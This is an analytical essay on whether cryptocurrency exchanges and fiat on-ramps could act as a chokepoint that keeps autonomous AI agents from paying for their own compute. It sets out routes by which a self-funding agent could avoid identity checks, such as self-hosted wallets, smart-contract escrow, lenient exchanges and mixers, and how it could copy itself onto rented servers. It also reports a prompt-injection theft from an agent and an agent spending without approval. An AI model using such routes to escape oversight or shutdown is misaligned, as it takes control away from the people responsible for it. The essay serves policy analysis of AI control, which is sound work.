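# Cryptocurrency exchanges and fiat on-ramps as a payment chokepoint for autonomous AI agents

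## Exchanges, wallets and the path from money to compute

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser, that works towards a goal without a person approving each step. It needs compute, meaning processors, a server, and often paid access to a model on someone else's machines. A person or company normally pays for this and can cut off the agent's compute by stopping payment. An agent without such a sponsor would have to obtain the money and make the payments itself.

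Cryptocurrency moves over the internet without a bank, so it seems a natural way for an AI agent to pay. Many people buy and sell it through companies that exchange it for ordinary money, and many countries require those companies to verify their customers' identities. The companies are therefore a possible chokepoint, a place that most payments must pass through and where someone can watch or stop them. Whether they would be one for an AI agent depends on how its payments travel.

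### Paying for a server by card

Suppose a buyer rents a server from a hosting company for $50 a month and enters a Visa or Mastercard number at checkout. *Payment Cards* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists the participants in such a payment: the buyer, the merchant (here the hosting company), the issuer (the bank that gave the buyer the card), the acquirer (the merchant's bank, which works with a processing company), and the card network that connects the two banks.

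The payment then goes through three stages, which Stripe's *Merchant services credit card processing* calls authorization, clearing and settlement. During authorization, the processor sends the card details and the amount through the network to the issuer, which approves or declines the payment within seconds. The two banks exchange the final details of the sale during clearing, and the money moves during settlement.

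The issuer knows more about the buyer than any of these other parties. It checked the buyer's identity when it opened the account, it sees the merchant and the amount of each payment, and it can decline the payment. The network also sees the payment, but its power over a merchant is indirect. According to the UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025), a network typically has contracts with issuers and acquirers but not with cardholders or merchants. To remove a merchant, a network therefore has to go through the acquirer, which takes responsibility for the risks of every merchant it accepts. Mastercard and Visa together carried over 95% of UK card payments by value in 2021, so a merchant that loses both loses nearly all card customers.

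A card payment can also be reversed. If the buyer disputes the charge, the issuer can take the money back from the merchant through the acquirer, which is called a chargeback. GAO notes that merchants pay higher fees for online purchases because they carry a higher risk of fraud and chargebacks than in-person purchases.

Those fees are one reason software developers have looked beyond cards. US federal bodies paid an average of $1.06 in fees per card payment in fiscal year 2023, on payments that averaged about $59. Part of a card fee is fixed however small the purchase, which makes cards impractical for paying a tenth of a cent. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) expect that agents will need to make payments of about that size, in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of research on both technologies. Programmers have already built an open standard for such payments, x402, which lets software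 pay for a web request, usually in stablecoins.

### Keys, wallets and exchanges

A cryptocurrency exists as entries in a public ledger, the blockchain, and many independent computers keep copies of the ledger. Each entry assigns coins to an address, a string of characters that works somewhat like an account number. The address is derived from one of a pair of large numbers, the public key. The owner keeps the other number, the private key, secret and uses it to sign payments. A valid signature is enough for the computers to accept a payment. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) calls such addresses pseudonymous, because everyone can see the addresses and the amounts but the ledger contains no names.

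A wallet is the software or device that keeps the private keys. With a custodial wallet a company keeps them on the customer's behalf, so it can inspect the account, refuse a payment or lock the coins, much as a bank can. With a self-hosted wallet the user alone has the keys and no company stands in between. (Regulators tend to write "unhosted".)

An exchange is a business that swaps cryptocurrency for other cryptocurrency or for fiat money, which is state-issued money such as dollars in a bank account. It usually holds its customers' coins in custodial wallets. A service that turns fiat money into cryptocurrency is an on-ramp, and one that does the reverse is an off-ramp. Most large exchanges are both, and so are some brokers and cash machines.

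Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require companies to identify their customers and to check them before and during service. The rules apply to banks and, in many countries, now also to exchanges and other ramps. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering, wants every country to license or register such businesses and supervise them. Its standard places the duties on intermediaries and generally not on individuals who pay each other directly.

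A decentralized exchange is a program on a blockchain that swaps tokens directly from the user's wallet, so no company takes custody of them. It handles only tokens, so it cannot send or receive bank transfers. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) describes many of these exchanges as "decentralised in name only" and would hold the people who control them to the same duties as any other exchange.

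A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, nearly always the dollar. Typically, a company issues the coins in exchange for dollars and promises to redeem them one for one. The total in circulation reached $316 billion in October 2025, and fiat-backed coins made up 95% of it. The issuer deals directly with a limited set of customers, mostly exchanges and institutions, and checks their identity. Everyone else gets the coins from someone other than the issuer, and FATF points out that those who keep them in self-hosted wallets may never deal with a business required to check their identity.

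A stablecoin issuer can still see every transfer of its coins on the blockchain, and it can program the coin so that a particular address can no longer move it. Allen and colleagues report that the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, freeze coins at the request of sanctions authorities. A small minority of stablecoins have no central issuer and rely on other cryptocurrency or an algorithm, so there may be nobody who can freeze them.

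### The same server, paid in stablecoins

The buyer now wants to pay for the same $50 server from a self-hosted wallet instead of with a card. The buyer first needs coins in the wallet. The buyer may have bought them from an exchange, which then knows the buyer's name and the address it sent them to. Or another person may have sent them from their own wallet, as a gift or as pay for work, in which case the buyer has not shown anyone identification.

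The hosting company might accept stablecoins through Stripe, a large payment processor. According to Stripe's *Stablecoin payments*, the buyer picks "Crypto" at checkout and lands on a page that Stripe runs. There the buyer chooses a coin and a blockchain, connects a wallet and approves the payment. The documented steps don't require identification, although the hosting company may require it when the buyer opens an account.

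Under Stripe's *Stablecoin Payments* terms of April 2026, the buyer's coins go to an address belonging to a settlement provider, either Paxos or Bridge, rather than to the hosting company. The buyer's debt ends when the blockchain records the deposit. The provider converts the coins into dollars and sends the dollars to Stripe, which credits the hosting company. This lets a buyer with no dollars in a bank pay a hosting company that holds no coins.

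This purchase therefore does involve an off-ramp operated by a regulated firm, but the off-ramp's customer is the seller. Stripe and the settlement provider know who the hosting company is, but they know only the buyer's wallet address, the amount paid and whatever the public ledger reveals about where the coins came from. Stripe still excludes customers in sanctioned countries and caps each payment at $10,000. According to the vendor Eco, Stripe's 1.5% fee also covers screening the buyer's wallet for signs of money laundering. A wallet with a clean history could pass that screening without a name attached to it.

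The stablecoin's issuer and the blockchain's operators also take part in the payment. The issuer can freeze the buyer's coins before they move or at the next address. The operators process the transfer, but Marino and Juels see hardly any room for intervention there, since nobody can halt a payment without controlling a majority of the network's computers. They mention as an exception that Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, was rolled back at least once, undoing past entries.

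Card and stablecoin payments differ most in whether they can be reversed. Stripe's terms don't allow a stablecoin payment to be cancelled once the buyer has submitted it, and they provide no dispute process. The hosting company can choose to send a refund, in stablecoins, to the wallet that paid, but no bank can force it to. This makes an agent's payment mistakes hard to undo. An agent named Lobstar Wilde, for example, tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000.

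Stripe is a convenience for the seller, and a hosting company could do without it. The company could publish its own wallet address, keep the coins in a self-hosted wallet and pay its suppliers from there. The payment would then go from one self-hosted wallet to another without passing through any business that has a duty to identify anyone, and of the parties above, only the issuer could still stop it. The hosting company would have difficulty later, when it has to pay for electricity and staff, if the people it owes want dollars.

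### Accounts need a customer, wallets need a key

An AI agent is not a person in law, and BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blog by a vendor of blockchain services, notes that it has no name, date of birth, address or government-issued ID. The blog overstates the problem when it concludes that banking is structurally closed to agents and adds that no bank could sign up the thousands of short-lived helper programs that one agent may start for a single task. A bank doesn't need to sign up the programs if it has signed up their owner.

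Agents today normally pay through a person's account. Several products let an agent spend from a consumer's existing bank account or card, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have announced plans to build payments into the work of agents. The account holder has passed the identity check and is responsible for the agent's payments. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) describes a Washington Post journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. The purchase was unwelcome, but it was clear whose agent had made it.

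A self-hosted wallet involves no such owner. To make one, a program picks a very large random number as the private key and computes the address from it. This takes a fraction of a second, needs no internet connection and requires no one's permission. Software kits already give agents ready-made wallets, and Marino and Juels expect that an agent without a kit could write its own tools. Whoever has the key effectively owns the wallet, so a thief who copies an agent's key can take its money. In another case that Marino and Juels cite, an attacker slipped commands to an agent called AIxbt and got it to send away about $100,000 in cryptocurrency.

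A wallet does not reveal whether a human is behind it. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, observes that existing regulation can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent, but that the case is harder when the agent comes from an anonymous developer and runs on infrastructure that no single company operates. A self-funding agent, which pays its running costs from money it earns and controls, would be a harder case still, because there might be no one whose account a bank could close.

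An AI agent can easily create a wallet. The harder steps in buying compute are getting its first coins and finding a seller who accepts them.

### Which payments must still pass an identity check?

Denton thinks the ramps will remain a chokepoint even for agents that use cryptocurrency, while Marino and Juels think an agent could learn to avoid them. The answer depends on which payments for compute must pass through a business that checks identity. The two purchases above suggest considering separately how an agent gets money, keeps it, and finds someone who sells compute for it, because it may face a check at one step and not at the others. A business that knows the seller's name and only the buyer's wallet address can refuse an address that looks suspicious, but it cannot tell whether a person or a program is paying. Even if nearly all hosting companies use a service like Stripe's for convenience,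 an agent needs only the few that do not, provided they have enough compute to sell at a price it can afford. Little is known about how much people already buy with stablecoins without using a ramp. FATF has cases involving prohibited goods, but little data on anything broader.

The evidence comes from several kinds of sources, none of which settles the question alone, and much of it concerns people rather than software. Theorists argue from the way financial networks concentrate around a few large firms. Historical cases include card networks cutting off criminal sellers and the US sanctions on Tornado Cash, a mixer (a service or program that pools many users' coins to hide who paid whom). Tracing studies follow criminal money along the public ledger to the places where its owners cash out, and enforcement cases and freezes by stablecoin issuers give some idea of how well identity checks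 and blocks work in practice. The evidence on agents themselves consists of counts of the payments they make, tests of whether AI models can obtain money and accounts, and a few cases in which agents buy their own compute. The evidence about criminals may not fully apply to agents, because a thief usually wants dollars to spend on things like houses and cars and so has to find an off-ramp, while an agent that wants only compute doesn't need one if it can find a seller who takes coins.

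## Arguments for and against control through exchanges

### Finance as a substitute for an off switch

Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, made his case on its staff blog, where the views are the writers' own. He notes that governments that want to regulate the training of powerful AI models have looked to computer chips, because a few firms make them and officials can count large stocks of them and keep people from buying more. Controls on chips do less about a model that already exists, so Denton turns to access to money, which an agent also needs and others can withhold. An agent with money could hire people for tasks it cannot do, buy advertising, or rent computers and copy itself onto them.

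He argues that payments share the useful features of chips. Every payment has an amount, so a regulator can set a limit. Most payments go through a few large firms, which can see and refuse them, and already do so under sanctions and anti-money-laundering laws. A program that runs in several countries may have no single off switch. If it depends on firms such as Visa, Stripe or SWIFT (the service banks use to send each other payment instructions), those firms could stop it by refusing to serve it, and could restore service if the alarm proved false.

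Denton sketches rules that would make this possible. Owners would register the wallets their agents control. Regulators could cap what an agent spends or limit what it buys, and payment firms would flag unusual payments for review. Authorities would also prepare emergency powers to deny service. The extra restrictions would apply only to agents, so people would keep their present freedom over their own money.

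Cryptocurrency is the obvious gap in this plan. Denton responds that most important economic activity, including hiring and procurement, still happens within the regulated financial system, so an agent holding cryptocurrency would still need a ramp to convert it to fiat currency. He also expects cryptocurrency networks to concentrate over time around exchanges and stablecoin issuers. In his view, the firms don't have to catch every payment because enforcement only has to impose "adequate frictions", but he doesn't say how much friction would be adequate.

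### Why payments concentrate

Denton takes his theory from Farrell and Newman (2019), two political scientists who study how states use financial and information networks against each other. *Weaponized Interdependence* argues that in such networks a few hubs tend, over time, to gain far more connections than the other members. A bank that needs a messaging service picks the one other banks already use, which makes that service more attractive to the next bank. SWIFT connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, the year of its first message, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted cheaper and faster payments and did not plan to create an instrument of foreign policy.

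A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The state can also bar others from the hub or punish them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state may have one power without the other. For example, the United States gathered a great deal of intelligence from the American companies at the centre of the internet, but it lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off.

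Anyone can watch payments on a public blockchain without controlling a hub, but watching them does not let anyone stop them.

The history of the internet supports Denton's prediction that cryptocurrency will concentrate. Farrell and Newman report that 97% of internet traffic between continents came to run through roughly 300 cables, and that a few companies came to dominate online commerce. In the early 1990s, many people had believed that nobody could control the internet, because its messages could route around any blockage. But hubs can form even in a technology that doesn't require them, if they make it cheaper or easier to use.

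Farrell and Newman also describe limits to their theory. The international oil market has too many buyers and sellers to have a single point of control. They write that a blockchain ledger "could mute chokepoint strategies", although it would bring risks of its own. A hub also lasts only while staying is less of a burden for its users than leaving, so a state that often uses it as a weapon gives others a reason to build an alternative.

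Another problem with Denton's use of the theory is that an agent may need far fewer partners than states and banks, which are Farrell and Newman's main examples. Losing SWIFT would hurt a large bank badly even if it could still reach a few other banks by another route, but an agent may need only one seller of compute and one way to pay it.

### How an agent might avoid the controls

Marino and Juels accept that banks are a chokepoint for fiat money, and that exchanges, cash machines, custodial wallets and stablecoin issuers allow some control over cryptocurrency, but they doubt that the controls would hold. People already avoid them by dealing with businesses that check identity poorly or operate where no rules apply, and by using mixers to hide where coins came from. An agent could be instructed to do the same, or learn to do it, and then send cryptocurrency freely.

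The agent might also win a seller's trust more easily than an anonymous human buyer once could. It could put its coins in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold coins and pay them out when some condition is met. In most cases nobody can alter the contract afterwards, including its creator. A seller who knows nothing about the buyer can see that the coins are already in the contract and will be released on delivery. Marino and Juels mention sellers of compute among the suppliers an agent could attract this way.

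Most of Marino and Juels's examples involve obvious crimes such as pyramid schemes, but the one that poses the biggest problem for Denton's argument is an agent that trades cryptocurrency in the ordinary way and uses the profit to buy compute. Until the agent does harm with that compute, an exchange or issuer would have no particular reason to block its wallet, which would trade much like thousands of others.

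Marino and Juels offer limited evidence. They argue from the properties of the technology and report no experiment in which an agent gets past an identity check. They concede that ramps, freezes and the public ledger would make the harms milder, and some of their proposals depend on these controls. For example, they suggest that stablecoin issuers could require proof of a human's approval before an unusual payment goes through. They also note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. This is good evidence that freezes don't deter everyone, but it doesn't show how much money the launderers lose.

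### Which purchases need a ramp?

Whether a purchase needs a ramp depends on what the agent holds and what the seller takes.

| | Seller takes fiat money | Seller takes cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds fiat money | Only a bank or card | An on-ramp |
| Agent holds cryptocurrency | An off-ramp, used by the agent or on the seller's behalf | None for the purchase itself, but the seller may need an off-ramp later |

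An agent that holds fiat money normally uses an account whose owner a bank has already identified. If the seller wants payment in cryptocurrency, the on-ramp adds another check.

When an agent has coins and the seller wants dollars, the payment passes through an off-ramp, as Denton says, but whether the agent is asked to identify itself depends on who uses the ramp. If the agent sells its coins to an exchange, the exchange will want to identify it as a customer. In the Stripe purchase described earlier, a settlement provider converted the coins for the hosting company and knew the buyer only by its wallet address.

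The dispute is mainly about the remaining case, in which an agent with coins pays a seller who accepts them. US rules have long treated this kind of spending lightly. FinCEN (2013), the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, distinguished people who use virtual currency from businesses that exchange or issue it. The businesses must register, keep records and report to the government. Someone who spends coins on goods or services has none of these duties, whether they bought, mined or earned the coins. Allen and colleagues conclude that financial regulation has come to apply mainly at the ramps.

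FinCEN's definition of a user covers only people and legally recognised entities, such as companies, so it excludes AI agents. A person who directs an agent is presumably the user, but Allen and colleagues point out that if nobody directs the agent, it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue.

If a hosting company converts its coins to pay its bills, the exchange can ask where they came from or refuse to take them. This gives the exchange some influence over the hosting company, but only indirect influence over the agent. The company may convert coins from many customers together, weeks after the agent has used the compute. It may also pay some suppliers in coins and convert less than it earns.

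The same reasoning applies to the agent's income. An agent paid in dollars needs an account or an on-ramp before it can buy from a seller who wants coins. But if its customers pay in coins and its suppliers accept them, it can keep earning and spending without a ramp.

### What a self-funding agent has to earn

Avoiding ramps helps an agent only if it can cover its costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence that an agent might reach:

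1. The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor provides its accounts and compute and can stop it by taking them away.
2. The agent controls its own money and earns enough to pay its costs. It still runs on a particular host or through an account tied to someone's identity, so whoever controls that host or account can shut it down however rich it is.
3. The agent can rent new machines and copy itself onto them. It persists as long as new copies start faster than other people shut down the old ones.
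4. The agent can also change its strategy and its code when markets or rules change.

Control through exchanges would work mostly by keeping agents from reaching the second level, or by slowing their spread at the third. Qu and colleagues define the threshold for the second level as

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, say a day, and C_op is what it costs to operate over the same period. The costs are the sum of five items: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts.

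The transaction fees in this formula are those for sending cryptocurrency. An agent that has to deal with ramps might also pay to convert its money, and might lose some of it to a freeze, a theft or a dishonest trader. Suppose that conversion takes a share c of its revenue and that there is a chance q of losing the funds before the agent can spend them. With R now standing for expected revenue, the agent breaks even on average if

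R(1−c)(1−q) ≥ C_op.

This extension is not from Qu and colleagues, and the numbers below are illustrative. They are based on an agent that converts everything it earns and has costs of $100 a day.

If conversion costs 5% and the chance of loss is 10%, the agent keeps on average 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of each dollar, so it needs to earn about $117 a day to keep $100. If conversion costs 20% and the chance of loss is 30%, it keeps on average 56 cents of each dollar and needs to earn about $179.

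Whether Denton's friction is adequate depends on the agent's profit margin. An agent that earns $110 a day can't afford even the milder friction. One that earns $500 a day can afford the harsher friction, and would lose money only if it kept less than 20 cents of each dollar. With a 20% conversion cost, that would require a chance of loss above 75%.

Avoiding the ramp altogether also removes only part of the agent's financial burden. With no conversion cost, the agent needs $111 a day instead of $117 at a 10% chance of loss, and $143 instead of $179 at a 30% chance. In the milder case, most of the burden comes from the risk of losing the money, and an agent that never uses an exchange may still face theft, fraud and a freeze by the stablecoin issuer.

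Competition makes small costs more important. A company's agent can do the same work and receive payment through the company's bank account with much less trouble. If many such agents compete and push the price of $100 worth of work down to about $100, an independent agent that needs $117 will find few customers. In response to a more general doubt about profitability, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to make money only in some narrow field or at certain times, and they expect operating costs to fall. Cheaper models would help the company's agent just as much, though, so the independent agent would still need work at which it has an advantage or that companies are unwilling to do.

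An average can also obscure the risk of running out of money. Suppose the agent has no savings and pays for its server each day out of that day's income. If it has an independent 10% chance each day of losing that income, it has a 52% chance of missing at least one payment in a week. If the daily chance is 30%, the weekly chance rises to 92%. Savings would cover the payment on a day without income, but they would also increase the amount a thief could steal or an issuer could freeze.

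Friction has its largest effect on copying. Suppose an agent earns $200 a day, again with costs of $100, and setting up a new copy costs $500. Under the milder toll, the agent has $71 a day left over and can pay for a copy in about a week. Under the harsher toll, it has $12 a day left and needs about six weeks. The agent survives in both cases, but it spreads far more slowly under the harsher toll, which gives people more time to find its copies and shut them down.

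Qu and colleagues conclude that centralized control "affects prevalence, not existence". The arithmetic fits that view as long as some sellers still deal with the agent and it doesn't lose nearly everything it earns. They treat this as a reply to people who think control will work, but for many purposes lower prevalence would be a considerable success. Controls that reduced thousands of self-funding agents to ten could satisfy a regulator worried about their number, but not one who thinks a single capable agent could do catastrophic damage.

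### Four conditions for a working chokepoint

Exchanges and other ramps can control an agent's payments, rather than just make them more expensive, only if the agent needs to convert its money and has few alternatives to the ramps. The law must also cover nearly all ramps, and their staff or software must be able to recognise the payments they are supposed to stop.

Substitutes for exchanges outnumber the exchanges themselves. A person may be willing to swap coins privately, a customer may pay the agent in the coin it needs, and a decentralized exchange can turn one token into another. Each substitute has drawbacks. For instance, coins without an issuer can't be frozen by one, but their prices often swing widely, which is awkward for an agent with a server bill in dollars. Denton expects the market to concentrate, which could leave some substitutes with few users and make them expensive or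 unreliable. This would strengthen control through exchanges only if the substitutes became bad enough to keep agents from using them.

Legal control over exchanges depends partly on where they are. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and institutions capable of using it, and that where hubs are spread over several countries, those countries may have to act together. SWIFT is headquartered near Brussels, but the European Union managed to control it only when every member state agreed to formal sanctions. Exchanges are spread over many more countries, and FATF says some of these countries still need technical help because they lack adequate rules and supervision for stablecoins. A customer can reach an exchange in a country with lax rules over the internet about as easily as one at home.

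The weakest part of Denton's plan for cryptocurrency is recognizing agents, which is necessary because he wants them to face restrictions that people don't. A bank can ask its customer to declare that an agent will use the account, but anyone can create a self-hosted wallet without declaring anything. Marino and Juels suggest looking for signs of agents in transaction patterns, but the simple programs that many people already use to trade would leave similar patterns. An exchange that has a list of addresses holding stolen coins can block them whether a person or a program has the keys. However, that list would not include the addresses of an agent that has escaped its owner and earns its money honestly.

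An agent's need to convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money may change fastest. Denton writes only that most important economic activity is tied to the regulated financial system "at present". FATF wants countries to watch whether stablecoins become common enough that people can buy goods and services with little or no use of ramps. Qu and colleagues name two services that already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and they say cloud services that accept it are emerging. If an agent can pay for everything it needs in cryptocurrency, strict checks at exchanges won't stop it, because its payments don't go through an exchange.

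An agent's developer may need to convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money even if the agent doesn't. Qu and colleagues think the first such agents will probably share a wallet with their developers or pay them part of the profits, since this gives developers a reason to build them. A developer who wants to spend the profits on rent will probably have to use an off-ramp, and investigators could then look for the developer. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the agent by withdrawing the money. Neither approach would help with an agent whose developer gave it its own wallet and then abandoned it.

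### Cashing out and spending

Most evidence about cryptocurrency and crime concerns thieves who cash out. An agent that buys compute spends its coins instead, and that difference affects how well a chokepoint would work.

An agent has some advantages over a thief. A thief may have to move millions of dollars at once, in coins the victim has already reported stolen. An agent with a $100 daily budget makes small payments, and if it earned the money honestly, nobody will have reported the coins stolen.

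Some differences between a thief and an AI agent favour the authorities. A thief can leave stolen coins alone for years until investigators lose interest, but an agent that stops paying for its server stops running. The thief also has a legal identity, or can find an accomplice who has one, while an agent would need to persuade or pay someone to help. Failing to stop an agent's payment is also less final than failing to stop a thief's withdrawal. An exchange can do little once the thief has the dollars, but a hosting company can still turn off the agent's server the day after it is paid for.

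If research found that most stolen coins end up at exchanges, we would know where thieves get their dollars but not what share of an agent's purchases would pass through an exchange. Cashing out is also better documented than spending, because exchanges keep customer files and can hand them to the police. When one self-hosted wallet pays another, the ledger shows the amount but not necessarily what was bought, or whether the payment was for a purchase at all. The shortage of data on stablecoin purchases is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

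A self-funding agent is more like a criminal who rents servers with cryptocurrency than a thief who cashes out stolen coins, because it also needs a host that will accept cryptocurrency and keep its server running after someone complains.

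## When card networks cut off criminal sellers

Between 2010 and 2014, researchers observed several cases in which online criminals lost their means of taking payment. The criminals sold counterfeit pills, pirated software, fake antivirus programs and attacks on other people's websites. These cases are close to experiments on a payment chokepoint, because in most of them someone collected data before and after the cutoff. They also gave rise to a popular story that the criminals moved to cryptocurrency after banks and card networks shut them out. If that were generally true, strict exchanges might only push AI agents towards some other way of paying.

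### What a seller needs to take cards

A seller who wants to take cards needs a merchant account with an acquiring bank or a company that works on the bank's behalf. If the merchant disappears, the bank must cover any chargebacks, so it charges riskier businesses more. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) report in *Priceless* that an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales, while an online pharmacy might pay 10% or more. The bank also commonly holds back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A merchant that loses its account can also lose this money, which can exceed $1 million for a large seller.

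Sellers of fake antivirus software depended on their merchant accounts. Their programs displayed false warnings of infection and charged victims for a licence that made the warnings stop. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues, 2011) examines three of these businesses, using servers obtained from the hosting companies that had shut them down. The three took more than $130 million from victims, nearly all of it by card. They also gave refunds, since too many chargebacks could lose them their accounts. The largest refunded about 150,000 sales, worth $11 million. After its main processor froze its account for about a month in March 2009, it refunded more sales and had fewer chargebacks.

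Stone-Gross and colleagues put this into a simple model. Suppose that a seller receives q requests for refunds in a day, that it has had C chargebacks so far, and that the card company will cut it off at L. The number of refunds it grants is

αq while L − C ≥ D, and (α + β)q once L − C < D.

α is the share of requests that the seller normally grants, D is the distance from the limit at which it starts granting more, and β is the extra share it then grants. An honest seller would have no reason to change its policy near the limit, so its β would be zero. In one of the three businesses, 100 more chargebacks in a day were associated with about 64 more refunds, after adjusting for recent sales. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 16 to 112, and a wave of angry customers could raise both chargebacks and refunds even if the seller's policy stayed the same. But together with the events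 of 2009, it suggests that the threat of losing the account changed how the fraud worked without ending it.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam e-mails between August and October 2010, and picked out the shops that sold pills, pirated software and imitation luxury goods. The shops used about 69,000 domain names but belonged to only 45 organisations, known as affiliate programs. These programs run the shops, take the payments and pay independent spammers a commission for each customer they bring.

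A customer who pays by card cannot normally see which bank the seller uses, so Levchenko and colleagues bought goods from shops advertised by spam. A card issuer gave them a new prepaid Visa card for each purchase and let them see its records, which identified the seller's bank, known as the acquiring bank. They attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorized. Those 76 went through only 13 banks. When the researchers weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60%.

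These percentages depend on the assumption that all the shops in a program used the same bank, which was true in the test purchases with two exceptions. They also measure advertising rather than sales, so they would give too much weight to a program that sent a lot of spam but sold little.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domain names. But a spammer could buy another name for less than a dollar, or rent another server from one of thousands of hosts for as little as $30 a month. Getting a new merchant account took days or weeks, and the researchers found nobody who would supply one in under five days. They kept placing orders for four more months. Many of the programs changed banks during that time, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers.

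Farrell and Newman attribute concentration to the advantages of joining the hub that everyone else uses. The spammers, by contrast, relied on a few banks because nearly all the others refused them. Similarly, if most exchanges turned away agents with no identified owner, the few that still accepted them would carry most of that traffic and be easier for the authorities to find.

### What happened when the accounts closed

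McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, made 676 attempts over two years to order from 40 programs, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling software, and succeeded 429 times. During that time the card industry began to act. In June 2011 Visa put online pharmacies in its high-risk class and raised its fines for banks that broke the rules. From November, companies whose products the programs counterfeited made their own test purchases and complained to the card networks, which told the acquiring banks to deal with the merchants.

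The researchers obtained the details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account stopped appearing in purchases within 30 days. To find out whether losing the account hurt the seller, the researchers looked at the next orders they had placed with the same program, for 48 accounts that disappeared after a complaint and 185 that disappeared without one.

| Next orders from the same program | After a complaint | No complaint |
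|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| None succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

Sellers usually lost their bank after a complaint, since far fewer could open or use another account there. But most found a different bank, and the share that could no longer take the researchers' cards was hardly higher than among sellers who had lost an account for other reasons. The table counts accounts rather than businesses, and one program might have lost several accounts. Some orders may also have failed because sellers recognised a test buyer and refused the sale.

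The combined figures hide a large difference between software sellers and pharmacies. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 (38%) had no successful orders afterward, compared with 18% of accounts that drew none. For pharmacies it was 4 of 32 (13%), lower than the 18% for accounts without complaints. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign against pirated software worked better because one large manufacturer pursued every program in the market and then every new account that a program opened. A bank that took on one of these programs could expect trouble almost at once. In late November 2011, the software program OEMPay told its partners that it was closing while it looked for a new processor, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programs had closed. The pharmacies were more numerous and made more money, and the complaints against them were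 less thorough.

The numbers for software are small, and two programs escaped by dropping the complaining company's products while they kept selling pirated copies of everyone else's. Under the networks' rules, only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand, and no other owner did.

Illegal pharmacies also began to check their customers in order to keep out test buyers. Fourteen of them telephoned buyers to confirm orders, and some asked for a copy of an identity document or a prescription. One spammer complained that his new customers cancelled as soon as they learned of the requirement, and another said that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Other pharmacies gave the card network a false description of their trade. About a tenth of pharmacy payments were mislabelled in 2010, but the share rose to almost half over the study's last eight months. A few sellers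 put their sales through the account of an unrelated business, in one case a car rental agency in Spain. Banks closed such arrangements as soon as they learned of them.

After losing card processing, some pharmacies tried money transfers, electronic cheques and cash on delivery, and some software sellers tried PayPal and then Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues write of the software sellers that "by all accounts this has not been successful". So in the most closely watched cut-off, sellers tried cryptocurrency, but their customers did not switch to it.

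### PayPal and the sellers of attacks

By 2014, when Bitcoin was better known, PayPal acted against a different kind of seller called a "booter". A booter is a website that charges a subscription of about $10 to $300 a month to flood another site or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) tracked 23 booters that accepted PayPal. After six weeks, they began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them along with others it found itself.

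Before the reports began, 70% to 80% of the booters could take PayPal on a typical day. The share fell to about 50% within two days and later to around 10%, then varied between 10% and 30%. The average life of a booter's PayPal account fell from about eight days to about three. When PayPal froze an account, the booter also lost whatever money was in it. Seven of the 23 booters closed, and most of the others switched to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

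This is the clearest documented case of a payment cut-off pushing sellers towards cryptocurrency, because the same sellers changed their payment methods while researchers were tracking them. The move probably lost them many paying customers. Leaked records from Lizard Stresser, a booter that took only Bitcoin, showed that fewer than 2% of the people who registered ever paid, compared with 15% and 23% for two booters that also took PayPal. Karami and colleagues caution that Lizard Stresser had been in the news, so many people may have registered out of curiosity. However, 42 of the 225 messages to its support desk mentioned wanting to pay by PayPal, and one sender said he had no bitcoins.

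The sample of 23 booters included only those that used PayPal at least once after the campaign began, which left out any that gave up PayPal or closed on the first day. The true effect may therefore have been larger. The researchers also had to look for new accounts every day, and nobody knows how quickly the booters would have recovered once the searches stopped.

### The fake antivirus collapse of 2011

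The popular story depends most on the example of fake antivirus software, or scareware. In June 2011, police in the United States and seven other countries seized computers from a gang that had used scareware to take $72 million. On 23 June, Russian police arrested Pavel Vrublevsky, a co-founder of the payment company ChronoPay, on a charge of hiring a hacker to attack its competitors. All three fake antivirus businesses that Stone-Gross and colleagues studied had used ChronoPay to process card payments.

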